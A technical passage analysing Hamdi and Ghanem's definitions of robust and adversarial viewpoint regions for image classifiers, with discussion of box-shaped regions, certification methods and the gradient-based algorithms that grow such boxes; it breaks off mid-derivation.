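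Hamdi and Ghanem's definitions use only f, the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The answer must be right if f is above 1/2 and wrong if f is below 1/K, the average over the K labels. Between these values, it depends on how the remaining confidence is divided among the other labels. With a thousand labels, f = 0.05 can be enough for a right answer, but f = 0.45 gives a wrong one if another label gets 0.55. The mean of f over a box can therefore be low enough for the box to count as adversarial even when every answer in it is right, or too high even when the box is full of errors.

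The same calculation with Markov's inequality is far less useful on the adversarial side. If the mean of f is at most ε_m, then f reaches 1/K on at most a share K × ε_m of the box. With K = 1,000 and ε_m = 0.05, this upper limit is 50, or 5,000%, which rules nothing out. To guarantee errors on 90% of the box from the mean alone, ε_m would have to be at most 0.0001, whereas 0.05 was enough to guarantee right answers on 90% on the robust side. The two sides match only when there are two labels, because f below 1/2 is then equivalent to an error.

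Real networks probably behave better than this worst case, because a low score for the true label often comes with a high score for a wrong one. An algorithm can avoid relying on this tendency by recording the margin M(u), which requires no extra network evaluations because the network already computes the scores of all labels.

Averages over a large region are especially hard to interpret. If ε_m were 0.1 and a shape only just passed Hamdi and Ghanem's selection, the entire semantic space would meet the mean condition for an adversarial region, even if ResNet recognised the shape with full confidence over a tenth of all views.

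### The variance condition for adversarial regions

Hamdi and Ghanem give two incompatible accounts of an adversarial region. They define it by

E[f(u)] ≤ ε_m and Var[f(u)] ≥ ε_v,

and then state the identity

Φ_adv(f) = Φ_robust(1 − f).

Φ_robust takes a confidence function f, a shape and a starting point and returns a robust box, while Φ_adv takes the same inputs and returns an adversarial box. One can find adversarial regions of f by looking for robust regions of the flipped function 1 − f.

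The definition and the identity set the same condition on the mean, because the mean of 1 − f is at least 1 − ε_m exactly when the mean of f is at most ε_m. But f and 1 − f have the same variance, so the identity requires Var[f(u)] ≤ ε_v, while the definition requires Var[f(u)] ≥ ε_v. Only a box whose variance is exactly ε_v satisfies both variance conditions.

The definition as printed can exclude every region. Since f lies between 0 and 1, f² is never larger than f. Writing m for the mean of f,

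Var[f] = E[f²] − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

The bound m(1 − m) increases with m for m below 1/2, so if m ≤ ε_m < 1/2, the variance is at most ε_m(1 − ε_m). For ε_m = 0.05 this limit is 0.0475, so no box can be adversarial if ε_v is larger. Smaller values of ε_v give strange results. With ε_v = 0.04, the mean has to lie between about 0.042 and 0.05, and f has to be close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so the classifier must recognise the object with near certainty in 4% to 5% of the box's volume. A box where f is 0 at every point is the clearest case of persistent failure, but its variance is zero, so it does not count as adversarial for any positive ε_v.

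An adversarial region should have a low mean and a variance of at most ε_v, as in the identity. The printed inequality may have come from reversing both conditions for a robust region, since Hamdi and Ghanem describe Φ_adv as the complementary operator, but this is a guess. High variance is still useful for identifying boxes that straddle the edge of a failure region. The mistake hardly affects their experiments, because their algorithms optimise quantities with no variance term. The variance condition could even be dropped for adversarial regions, because a low mean already keeps the variance low.

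### Decision regions

A decision region is the set of inputs to which a network gives a particular label. It depends only on the network, whereas an adversarial region also depends on the true class. For example, a picture of a teapot is adversarial if it lies in the decision region of some other label. A decision region can therefore be mostly correct and still contain misclassified inputs from another class.

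Decision regions in pixel space seem to have a simple overall shape. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, concluded from experiments that deep networks learn connected regions, in which a continuous path of images with the same label joins any two images. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in these regions. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop, then tried to stretch a surface of images across the loop so that every image on it kept the label, moving any point that had the wrong label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tried, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks. The method correctly failed on an artificial region with a known, sufficiently large hole. They checked labels only at sampled points, with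 a default resolution of half a brightness step per pixel, so they could have missed a very small hole.

Semantic maps, by contrast, do show holes, which are patches of low confidence surrounded by high confidence. The two findings are compatible because the map covers only the images that the renderer produces, which form a thin sheet in pixel space. The sheet of teapot views can cut through a decision region that has no holes and still leave a ring on the map, just as a horizontal cut through the wall of a soup bowl is a ring even though the bowl has no hole through it. A surface that keeps the label "teapot" may still span the ring in pixel space, but it has to leave the sheet, and Swaminathan and Akgün note that the images on their surfaces need not look natural.

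A connected decision region can cause errors. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) considers tasks in which the ideal region of a class consists of separate pieces. Under the paper's assumptions, a network with d input values can reproduce these pieces only if its width is at least d + 1. A narrower network has to connect them by a path through inputs that belong to another class. In an example with handwritten digits, such a path passes through an adversarial image of a 4.

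### Isolated regions, protrusions and traps

An error region can be separate from the rest of the area with the same label, or it can stick out from it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, define these two cases by size and shape. Their network divides the input space into flat-sided cells, each with one label, and adjacent cells with the same label form a component. For each component or cell, they draw the smallest cube that contains it and is centred on its centre of gravity. A component is isolated if half the side length of its cube is below a chosen limit R. A cell is protruding if it belongs to a larger component and points with its label fill less than a chosen share r of its cube. For example, in two dimensions, a rectangular cell 10° long and 1° wide fills a tenth of its 10° by 10° square. If the cell belongs to a larger component and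 r = 0.2, it is protruding unless other points with the same label fill at least another tenth of the square.

Sun and colleagues applied the definitions to handwritten digits shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, with R = 0.04 and r = 0.2. They found pictures of 0, 4, 6, 8 and 9 that the network labelled 2. The region labelled 2 formed a single component, so these errors lay in protrusions. This fits the evidence for connected decision regions, although 16-pixel images are very small. The definitions identify suspicious shapes but cannot establish that the label is wrong. A small isolated component may be labelled correctly if the class includes a rare and distinctive kind of picture. A large compact region of errors meets neither definition.

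A semantic trap is an adversarial region surrounded by a robust one in the semantic space. Hamdi and Ghanem introduced the term for patches on their maps, most visibly those of InceptionV3, where confidence drops sharply inside a region of high confidence. Traps are dangerous because the classifier's confidence on the surrounding views doesn't reveal them. A patch of 6° by 5° covers 1/1,200 of Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic space, and a test with 100 random views would miss it about 92% of the time. If the patch lies inside the 40° by 25° box described earlier, the box still passes the average test, so a region can contain a trap and still be robust by their definition.

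Whether a failure counts as a trap depends on which parameters vary. With azimuth alone, any failing interval between two robust intervals is a trap. If elevation also varies, the interval may turn out to be part of a long strip that reaches the edge of the map and so isn't enclosed. Similarly, a patch that is enclosed when only the two angles vary may be part of a larger failure when lighting varies too. Azimuths of 0° and 360° are the same view, so a single trap between 355° and 5° appears on the plot as two separate failures, one at each side.

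## Why regions are described by axis-aligned boxes

The definitions of robust and adversarial regions work for connected sets of any shape, but Hamdi and Ghanem's search can return only an axis-aligned box. The case for that restriction rests on five premises:

- A box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers to describe.
- Deciding whether a point lies inside it takes at most 2n comparisons.
- Its volume is the product of its side lengths.
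- Each side gives a tolerance for one parameter.
- Many verifiers, the programs that try to prove a statement about every input in a set, work with intervals and so accept boxes directly.

Axis-aligned boxes do need less storage and arithmetic than tilted boxes or ellipsoids, but the savings hardly matter when there are few parameters. With n parameters, a tilted box needs another n(n − 1)/2 numbers for its orientation. For eight parameters, that makes 44 numbers instead of 16, and an ellipsoid also needs 44. Testing whether a point lies in either shape takes roughly n² = 64 multiplications, while a single run of ResNet50 takes about four billion. Tilting a box leaves its volume formula unchanged, and the formula for an ellipsoid is nearly as short. The savings do matter in pixel space, where an axis-aligned box for a 28 by 28 digit needs 1,568 numbers and a tilted one needs more than 300,000.

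An interval-based verifier starts from a lower and an upper bound for each input, and these bounds define a box. To bound a weighted sum from above, it takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative one, and it repeats this layer by layer. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, note that methods like this, including their own, implicitly favour boxes because they bound each neuron without regard to the others in its layer. The bounds are loose when a box fits a layer's outputs poorly. Verifiers suit boxes because researchers built them that way, so their suitability is not evidence that robust regions are box-shaped. To use bounds on viewing angles, a verifier also needs a description of the renderer, because the network's inputs are pixels.

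### Tolerances for one parameter at a time

A better argument for boxes is that their sides are easy to read, and engineers have long relied on it. *Architecture Definition in Complex System Design Using Model Theory* (2019) recommends that designers always specify continuous variables as an orthotope, another name for a box, because they can then choose each value independently of the others. In *A systems design approach for the co-design of a humanoid robot arm* (2022), engineers looked for the largest box of torques, masses and controller settings that met their requirements, which let them work on the mechanics and the control in parallel. Louveaux and Mathieu (2013), in *A combinatorial branch-and-bound algorithm for box search*, justify boxes by arguing that an operator finds them easy to interpret and use. A camera installer could use a box of viewing angles in the same way, since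 any azimuth in the box works with any elevation in it.

This freedom requires the classifier to succeed everywhere in the box. A box can pass Hamdi and Ghanem's average test and still contain a patch of failures, so an installer could pick two permitted angles at which the classifier fails. Checking the corners would not rule out such failures. *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023), which looks for the largest box of settings for making biopharmaceuticals, warns that a process can stay within its limits at every corner and exceed them in between, because its response to the settings is curved.

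Each side of a box also holds only while the other parameters stay within their own sides, and a search can often lengthen one side by shortening another. The robot-arm engineers do this deliberately, accepting narrower ranges for control settings, which are easy to modify, to get wider ranges for other parameters. An azimuth tolerance of 40° may therefore reflect how the search divided the available room between azimuth and elevation. Being able to choose each parameter independently is also less useful when nobody sets the parameters. A drone descending towards an object changes its distance and elevation together, and may never produce most of the combinations in a box.

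### Slanted and round regions

Boxes fit badly when the acceptable values of one parameter depend on another. Suppose a camera's azimuth and a lamp's azimuth each vary over the same 100° range, and the classifier succeeds only when the two differ by at most 10°. If x and y are the two angles as fractions of that range, the robust set is the diagonal strip |x − y| ≤ 0.1 in the unit square. Its area is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

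If an axis-aligned box with sides p and q lies inside the strip, its lower right corner must satisfy x − y ≤ 0.1 and its upper left corner y − x ≤ 0.1. Adding the two conditions gives p + q ≤ 0.2, so the area pq is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about 5% of the strip. The largest box covers a smaller share of a narrower strip, such as 0.5% for |x − y| ≤ 0.01.

A box fits this example better if we replace the lamp's azimuth with its offset from the camera, d = y − x. The box with x from 0.1 to 0.9 and d from −0.1 to 0.1 has area 0.16 and covers 84% of the robust set. Its sides are still easy to interpret, and the offset is arguably more natural than the azimuth because it determines which part of the visible surface is in shadow. But someone has to notice the dependence before choosing the coordinates, and a box search in the original coordinates would return a small box with no indication of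 why it is small.

The fit also tends to get worse as parameters are added, even when the region is not slanted. If the robust set is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the largest box inside it is a cube with sides of length 2/√n. This cube fills 64% of the ball in two dimensions, 37% in three, 1.5% in eight and 0.4% in ten.

Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because a small shortfall in every direction multiplies into an enormous shortfall in volume. In two dimensions, the cube's side is 80% of the side of a cube with the same volume as the ball. In ten dimensions it is 58%, and it stays above 48% in any number of dimensions. There is also no particular reason to expect robust sets to be balls. If the robust set were a cube, the largest ball inside would fill 79% of it in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. In many dimensions, any fixed shape fills little of a region that has a different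 shape.

### Coordinates that distort volume

The largest box depends on how one measures each parameter, though switching from degrees to radians does not change it, because every volume is multiplied by the same factor. The search in *A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* maximises the product of the side lengths, each multiplied by a constant weight. These weights also combine into a single factor, so they do not affect which box is chosen and cannot be used to set priorities. Raising the side lengths to different powers would change which box is chosen.

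A non-linear change of scale can reverse which of two ranges is longer. Suppose a classifier works at camera distances from 1 to 2 metres and from 4 to 6 metres. In metres, the farther range is twice as long. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of distance counts the same, the nearer range is 1.7 times as long. Both ranges are still intervals, so a box remains a box if each parameter is rescaled separately. If the new coordinates combine the old ones, the box may not remain a box. In an example from *Multivariate Design of Experiments for Engineering Dimensional Analysis* (2017), a box of ranges for physical quantities becomes a slanted parallelotope in the logarithms of their dimensionless combinations.

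Viewing angles have this problem too. A camera at a fixed distance moves over a sphere around the object, and the circles of constant elevation shrink towards the top. The solid angle, which is the area on a sphere of radius 1, of a box with an azimuth range of Δ radians and elevations from e₁ to e₂ is

Δ × (sin e₂ − sin e₁).

The bracket is 0.174 for elevations from 0° to 10° and 0.015 for elevations from 80° to 90°. Two boxes that look equally large on a semantic map can therefore differ by a factor of eleven in the camera positions they cover. Hamdi and Ghanem measure volume in raw angles, so the top 10° of elevation makes up 10% of their semantic space but only 1.3% of the solid angle. Replacing the elevation e with sin e removes this distortion and still maps every box to a box. Solid angle is the right measure if the camera is equally likely to be in any direction, but a real application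 may need a different weighting.

The wrap-around of azimuth also causes trouble. The range from 350° through 0° to 10° cannot be written as 350 ≤ u ≤ 10, because no number satisfies both inequalities. It can be written as 350° to 370° if ranges may continue past 360°, but a program that combines boxes must then allow for two boxes overlapping in two separate pieces, whereas overlapping boxes on a straight scale always overlap in a single box. For example, the ranges from 0° to 200° and from 180° to 380° overlap from 0° to 20° and from 180° to 200°.

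*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) counts a certified region as better than any other region it contains, and uses volume to measure size. Containment doesn't depend on units or scale. Often, however, neither of two boxes contains the other, and ranking them then requires volume or some other measure that does depend on scale.

### Other shapes

The diagonal strip is a convenient test of the alternatives:

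| Shape inside the strip | Numbers needed | Share of the strip covered |
|---|---|---|
| One axis-aligned box | 4 | 5% |
| One ellipse | 5 | 82% |
| One box tilted by 45° | 5 | 95% |
| Ten axis-aligned boxes | 40 | 53% |
| 64 axis-aligned boxes | 256 | 88% |
| The exact hexagon | 12 | 100% |

Tilting the box gives by far the largest gain for a single extra number, but it makes the description harder to read, as any rotation of meaningful coordinates does. Liu and colleagues suggest tilted boxes, which they call oblique, for future work on pixels, where the orientation would show which pixels jointly affect the label.

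Some certification methods produce ellipsoids. Eiras and colleagues extend methods that certify a ball around an input by letting the region stretch by different amounts in different directions. A ball is simpler. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs into clusters and describes each candidate region by the cluster's centre and a radius, which takes n + 1 numbers. However, a single radius cannot express a separate tolerance for each dimension, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that the label may change near a cluster's edge.

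Polyhedra, shapes with flat faces at any angle, can describe the regions of many networks exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) show in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that networks of ReLU units, a common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero, have flat-sided cells like those of Sun and colleagues. Describing a cell takes one linear inequality per hidden unit and one per wrong label. For a network with 900 hidden units and 784 input pixels, that is about 700,000 numbers per cell, although many of the inequalities may be redundant. A region with one label can also extend over very many cells. Practical methods look for simpler polyhedra, as Dimitrov and colleagues do in PARADE, their method for provably adversarial regions.

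Several boxes keep the readable sides and can approximate any ordinary region as closely as one likes. In the strip, ten squares of side 0.1 fit along the diagonal. Placing the largest possible square in each of the 18 leftover triangles brings the coverage to 76%, and another round brings it to 88% with 64 boxes in total. Each round roughly doubles the number of boxes and halves the uncovered area. This is manageable with two parameters, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and an installer would rather have one pair of ranges than a list of 64.

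### What unequal sides reveal

Many certification methods let every pixel vary by up to the same amount, which gives a cube around the image. Letting the limit differ between pixels is the smallest departure from this, because the region is still an axis-aligned box. Liu and colleagues looked for the largest such box, centred on the image, in which a verifier could prove that the label stays the same.

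A linear classifier with two labels shows where the gain comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of m pixel values by a weight wⱼ, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the correct label when the total is positive. Let the total for the original image be t, and let εⱼ be the amount by which pixel j may move up or down. The lowest total in the box is t − Σ|wⱼ|εⱼ, so the label is safe as long as Σ|wⱼ|εⱼ stays below t. If all amounts are equal, the limit is ε = t/Σ|wⱼ|. If they may differ, the product of the sides is largest when every term |wⱼ|εⱼ is the same, which gives

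εⱼ = t / (m|wⱼ|).

A pixel with a tenth of another's weight gets a side ten times as long. The geometric mean of the sides, the m-th root of their product, is a fair way to compare the boxes. Allowing unequal sides multiplies it by the arithmetic mean of the |wⱼ| divided by their geometric mean. This factor measures how unevenly the classifier relies on its pixels. It is 1 for equal weights and 5/3 for two pixels with weights 1 and 9.

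Liu and colleagues measured the gain for networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). They trained some networks normally and others adversarially, using adversarial examples in which each pixel's value had changed by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives their averages, converted to the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. A half-side is how much a pixel's value may change in either direction.

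| Data and training | Equal half-side | Unequal half-sides, geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal (three networks) | 3.8 to 4.1 | 4.4 to 4.6 | 1.13 to 1.18 |
| MNIST, adversarial (three networks) | 5.6 to 8.8 | 14.9 to 21.4 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, normal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

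The wider search includes cubes among its candidates, so a perfect search could never give a ratio below 1, and only the size of the gain is informative. The gain is small for the normally trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. The ratio for SVHN is 3.3, but the starting cube allows each pixel only 0.3 of a brightness step, so it contains no other image with whole-number brightness values. Volume would be even more misleading than the ratio, since lengthening 784 sides by 5% multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁷.

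Adversarial training clearly increases the gain on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues infer that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer pixels and that their boundaries between labels run almost parallel to some pixel axes. In one MNIST image, some pixels could change by as much as 0.4, four times the largest change used in training, without changing the adversarially trained network's label. But the side lengths reflect only what the verifier could prove, so part of the difference may arise because adversarially trained networks are easier to verify.

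The lengths of the box's sides can also be plotted as an image that shows which pixels matter. Liu and colleagues did this for networks trained to tell a 1 from a 7. The plot looked like noise after normal training. With adversarial training, the sides were short in the upper middle, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 has none, and long along the vertical stroke that both digits share.

The proportions of the box also changed little from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues compared the lists of half-sides for pairs of MNIST test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists differ only by a constant factor and about 0.75 for random lists of positive numbers. For networks with 300 units per layer, the average similarity was 0.977 after normal training (minimum 0.50) and 0.996 after adversarial training (minimum 0.91). The proportions therefore depend more on the network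 than on the image, as with the linear classifier, where they are the same for every image.

Semantic parameters can't be ranked by side length as directly as pixels, which all share one brightness scale. There is no natural way to compare 40° of azimuth with a doubling of the lamp's strength. Comparing side lengths can mislead even when both parameters are angles. The 40° by 25° box used earlier is longer in azimuth, but it covers 11% of the azimuths in the semantic space and 25% of the elevations. A long side shows that a parameter matters little only if it is long relative to the range that the application needs.

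### Boxes in data analysis

Statisticians used boxes for a similar purpose well before this work on classifiers. In *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, Friedman and Fisher (1999) look for regions where the average of some output is unusually high or low, and describe them with simple rules. A rule such as "temperature between 20° and 25° and pressure below 3 bar" defines a box. If the output is the confidence f, a region with a high average is a candidate robust region under Hamdi and Ghanem's definition, and one with a low average is a candidate adversarial region.

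Their algorithm, the patient rule induction method or PRIM, shrinks a large box step by step:

1. Start with a box around all the data points.
2. For each side in turn, consider moving it inwards far enough to remove a small share of the points, such as 5%. Make the one cut that leaves the highest average.
3. Repeat until the box would contain fewer points than a chosen minimum.

*Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, a software manual by Duong, describes the result as a sequence of nested boxes. The method is called patient because each cut removes only a little of the data. Reducing the data to a tenth takes 45 cuts of 5%, whereas a method that halves the data each time needs only four. With eight parameters, four cuts cannot restrict every parameter, while 45 allow several for each, and a single bad cut does little damage. PRIM has trouble with strongly correlated inputs, as the diagonal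 strip suggests, and some statisticians rotate the data before peeling.

PRIM does not guarantee the best box. Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues studied how to find it in *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* (2002). Given points labelled good or bad, the maximum box problem is to find the box that contains the most good points and no bad ones. On a semantic map, the good points are those where the classifier is right, so the solution is the largest box that passes the universal test at every grid point. *Maximum-Weight Planar Boxes in O(n2) Time (and Better)*, by Barbay, Chan and colleagues (2014), studies a more general problem in which every point has a positive or negative weight and the box must have the largest possible total. This version can handle the average test. If each grid point has the weight f(u) − 0.95, a box's total is zero or more exactly when its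 mean confidence on the grid is at least 0.95.

Finding the best box gets much harder as the number of parameters grows. For P points in n dimensions, the method of Barbay and colleagues takes a number of steps roughly proportional to Pⁿ, and they argue that getting below P^(n/2) would require a breakthrough on a well-known problem in geometry. A two-angle map of about 4,000 points needs on the order of 16 million steps, a trivial computation, but the same number of points with eight parameters would need more than 10²⁸. *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis* proves that the problem is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed, so a method that is fast in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. These are worst-case results, and the paper's algorithm is meant to do better on real data by discarding whole groups of boxes that cannot beat the best one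 found so far. Hamdi and Ghanem grow a box from a single starting point instead of searching for the best one.

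## Growing a box outward from one point

Hamdi and Ghanem start with a tiny box around a chosen point u₀ and move its sides by gradient descent. Each step changes the bounds slightly in the direction that lowers a loss function. They give three algorithms, each with its own loss. The naive and black-box algorithms need only the value of f at a few points. The white-box algorithm also needs the gradient of f, which requires gradients from both the renderer and the network.

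With one parameter, the box is an interval from a to b, of width w = b − a. In the examples below, the parameter is an angle in degrees. Hamdi and Ghanem do not state their units, but degrees fit their rule of thumb that the step size η should be about a thousandth of the parameter's range, since they use η = 0.1 and their elevations cover 100°.

### Maximising the area alone

A natural first idea is to make the area under f between a and b as large as possible. The Leibniz rule gives the change in an integral when its limits move. Moving b to the right by a small amount δ adds a strip of width δ and height f(b), and moving a to the right removes a strip of height f(a). For the area I = ∫ₐᵇ f(u) du this means

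∂I/∂a = −f(a) and ∂I/∂b = f(b).

To increase I, each step replaces a with a − ηf(a) and b with b + ηf(b). Since f is a softmax value, it is always positive, so each step moves a left and b right. If f has the constant value c, every step adds 2ηc to the width, and a goes to minus infinity and b to plus infinity. Hamdi and Ghanem prove this divergence and give it as the reason for changing the loss.

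Divergence is a smaller problem where the classifier's confidence f falls close to zero. At a point where f = 0.001, a bound moves 0.0001° per step, or 0.08° over the full 800 steps. When the area is maximised, the bounds would therefore effectively stop at any sharp edge of a robust region, but this approach fails on objects that the classifier recognises from every side.

### The naive algorithm

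The naive loss subtracts the area and adds a penalty on size with weight λ:

L = −∫ₐᵇ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)².

Its derivatives are

∂L/∂a = f(a) − λ(b − a) and ∂L/∂b = −f(b) + λ(b − a).

Gradient descent subtracts η times these from the bounds, so b moves outward at the rate f(b) − λw and a at the rate f(a) − λw. On a flat stretch where f = c, each step changes the width by 2η(c − λw). The width grows while it is below c/λ, shrinks while it is above, and settles at

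w = c/λ.

This formula does not include the extent of the robust region. The experiments use λ = 0.1, and f is never above 1, so the final interval is at most 10 units wide. A teapot that the classifier recognises over 40° and one that it recognises over 300° both get an interval of 10° if the confidence on the plateau is 1, and 5° if it is 0.5, so the width is proportional to the height of the plateau. The region's edges affect the interval only when the region is narrower than c/λ. In a region 6° wide, for example, the bounds stop where f has fallen to about 0.6.

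The start determines where the interval lies. All intervals of width c/λ on a plateau have the same loss, so the interval stays centred on u₀, and two starts 20° apart on one plateau give intervals that do not overlap. Hamdi and Ghanem observed that the naive algorithm gives different bounds for different starts in the same region, and attributed this to local optima. On a plateau, the equal losses are enough to explain the difference. They chose λ by trial, keeping a value that detected regions they already knew to be robust. Their values, 0.07 to 0.1, correspond to maximum widths of about 14° down to 10°.

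### Comparing the interval with a shell around it

The other two algorithms compare the interval with a thin shell on either side. The shell extends from A to a and from b to B, where

A = a − αw/2 and B = b + αw/2.

The experiments use α = 0.05, so a 40° interval has a shell 1° wide on each side. A good interval should have high confidence inside and low confidence in the shell.

The idea comes from research on video. In *AutoLoc*, Shou, Gao and colleagues (2018) looked for the start and end of an action in a long video, using a score for how likely the action is at each moment. They chose the interval by minimising the average score just outside it minus the average score inside. They did this partly because scores sometimes dip briefly during an action, so cutting the video wherever the score falls below a threshold would split the action into pieces. Such a dip is usually noise in a video,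 but in a semantic map it may be a region where the classifier fails, so tolerating dips can do harm there.

On a plateau, the average of f in the shell equals its average inside the interval, so the loss of Shou and colleagues is zero for every interval there and gives no direction for growth. Hamdi and Ghanem replaced the averages with areas, which depend on the interval's width. They aim to minimise the ratio Area_out/Area_in, where Area_out is the area under f over the shell and Area_in is the area under f over the interval.

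Ratios are awkward to minimise, and Dinkelbach's method replaces them with differences. It works in rounds:

1. Choose a number λ, which here has nothing to do with the size penalty.
2. Find the interval that minimises Area_out − λ Area_in.
3. If the minimum is zero, λ is the smallest possible ratio. Otherwise set λ to the ratio of the interval just found and return to step 2.

Suppose there are two candidates, one with a shell area of 1 and an inner area of 40 (ratio 0.025), the other with 3 and 60 (ratio 0.05). Starting from λ = 1, the differences are −39 and −57. The second candidate has the smaller difference, so λ becomes its ratio, 0.05. The differences are now −1 and 0, so the method picks the first candidate and λ becomes 0.025. The differences are then 0 and 1.5, and the method stops with the first candidate. According to *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026), convergence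 is superlinear, meaning that the error shrinks by a larger factor each round. But step 2 requires the best interval overall, not just one better than its neighbours. *Energy Efficiency in Secure Multi-Antenna Systems* (2015) points out that this step becomes NP-hard when the functions lack suitable curvature, and a neural network's confidence isn't guaranteed to have it.

The black-box algorithm skips the rounds and fixes λ at 1. This changes the problem, although Hamdi and Ghanem describe it as a simplification. In the example, λ = 1 selects the candidate with the worse ratio. Fixing λ at 1 also makes the interval grow. On a plateau of height c, the shell area is αcw and the inner area is cw, so the ratio is α at every width. If the loss were the ratio itself, a small interval in the middle of a plateau would not change. The difference is cw(α − λ), which falls as the interval widens only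 if λ is larger than α.

### The black-box algorithm

With λ = 1 the loss is

L = ∫_A^B f(u) du − 2∫ₐᵇ f(u) du.

The outer limits depend on both bounds. When b moves right by δ, B moves right by (1 + α/2)δ and A moves left by (α/2)δ. The Leibniz rule therefore gives

∂L/∂a = −(1 + α/2) f(A) − (α/2) f(B) + 2f(a),

∂L/∂b = (1 + α/2) f(B) + (α/2) f(A) − 2f(b).

On a plateau with f = 1, b moves outward at the rate 2 − (1 + α/2) − α/2 = 1 − α, which is 0.095° per step for α = 0.05 and η = 0.1. In 800 steps each bound covers at most 76° of plateau. For an object that the classifier recognises from all 360°, the interval is therefore about 152° wide, limited only by the number of steps.

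Suppose that f drops from 1 to 0 at one azimuth. While b is inside the edge and B is past it, f(B) is 0 and the rate rises to 2 − α/2 = 1.975, so b approaches the edge faster. After b crosses, f(b) and f(B) are both 0. If A is still on the plateau, b moves back at the rate α/2, or 0.0025° per step, until it is inside again. If A has also left the plateau, b stops. In both cases, the bound ends within 0.2° of the edge. Two starts in the same region lead to nearly the same interval, provided that 800 steps are enough to reach both edges. Hamdi and Ghanem report this behaviour for both shell-based algorithms.

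A gentle edge gives a much worse result. Suppose f is 1 on a plateau 40° wide and falls linearly to 0 over 16° on either side. On the slopes, f(B) is below f(b), so the outward rate stays positive throughout. Starting from a tiny interval in the centre, 800 steps give a width of about 72°, which covers the plateau and almost all of both slopes. The mean confidence is 0.78 and the variance about 0.10, so the interval fails the average test under the earlier thresholds (a mean of at least 0.95 and a variance of at most 0.03). The shell locates where the confidence drops to near zero, which can be far beyond where the classifier starts to make mistakes. The paper's summary table lists the two shell-based algorithms as finding both strong and weak robust regions, and the naive one as finding only strong ones.

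A bound can also stop where f rises, but the rise just outside the interval must be steep. With f(A) = 1 and f(b) = 0.3, for example, the bound stops if f(B) is at least 0.56.

Running the same updates on 1 − f grows an adversarial interval. By the same reasoning, its bounds keep moving until 1 − f is close to 0, so where the confidence changes gradually, the interval can include many views that the classifier labels correctly.

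### The white-box algorithm

The white-box algorithm sets λ = α/β, where β is a small constant, and lets the shell become infinitely thin. Dividing the loss by λ leaves the minimiser unchanged and gives

(β/α) Area_out − Area_in.

A very thin shell has an area of about (αw/2)(f(a) + f(b)), so α cancels in the limit:

L = (β/2) w (f(a) + f(b)) − ∫ₐᵇ f(u) du.

The shell has turned into a penalty on confidence at the two ends. Differentiating produces the slope f′ at each bound:

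∂L/∂a = (β/2)(w f′(a) − f(b)) + (1 − β/2) f(a),

∂L/∂b = (β/2)(w f′(b) + f(a)) − (1 − β/2) f(b).

The paper has a plus sign before f(b) in the first line, but it should be a minus sign, as in the preceding step in the supplement. The error has little effect in one dimension because β is only 0.0009.

If f falls outward at b, the negative slope f′(b) pushes the bound further out, towards lower confidence, and if f rises, the slope pushes it back. Hamdi and Ghanem say that access to gradients improves the regions, but at β = 0.0009 the gradient term is usually tiny. For an interval of 40° and a slope of 0.0625 per degree, it changes the rate by about 0.001, while f(b) contributes up to 1. They also note that the update approaches the unregularised one as β goes to 0. On a plateau with f = 1, the rate is 1 − β = 0.9991, almost the same as when maximising the area alone, so the interval diverges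 there too if the steps continue.

### Two parameters

With two parameters the box is a rectangle with sides r₁ = b₁ − a₁ and r₂ = b₂ − a₂. Moving its right-hand side outward by δ adds a strip along the whole of that side, so the derivative now contains an integral of f along the side. The trapezoid rule estimates an integral from the two end values:

∫ₐᵇ f(u) du ≈ (b − a)(f(a) + f(b))/2.

The estimate is exact if f is linear between a and b. Hamdi and Ghanem bound its error by K(b − a)², where K is an upper bound on the absolute slope of f. The integral and its estimate both lie between 0 and b − a, so the error is never more than b − a, and the bound is informative only for sides shorter than 1/K. If K is 0.0625 per degree, 1/K is 16°.

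For the naive loss, with the penalty (λ/2)(r₁² + r₂²), the four updates are:

- ∂L/∂a₁ ≈ (r₂/2)(f(a₁, a₂) + f(a₁, b₂)) − λr₁
- ∂L/∂b₁ ≈ −(r₂/2)(f(b₁, a₂) + f(b₁, b₂)) + λr₁
- ∂L/∂a₂ ≈ (r₁/2)(f(a₁, a₂) + f(b₁, a₂)) − λr₂
- ∂L/∂b₂ ≈ −(r₁/2)(f(a₁, b₂) + f(b₁, b₂)) + λr₂

The black-box loss also needs the corners of the outer rectangle, whose sides run from A₁ to B₁ and from A₂ to B₂. Write S_b for the sum of f at the two right-hand corners of the box, S_B for the sum at the two right-hand corners of the outer rectangle, and S_A for the sum at its two left-hand corners. Then

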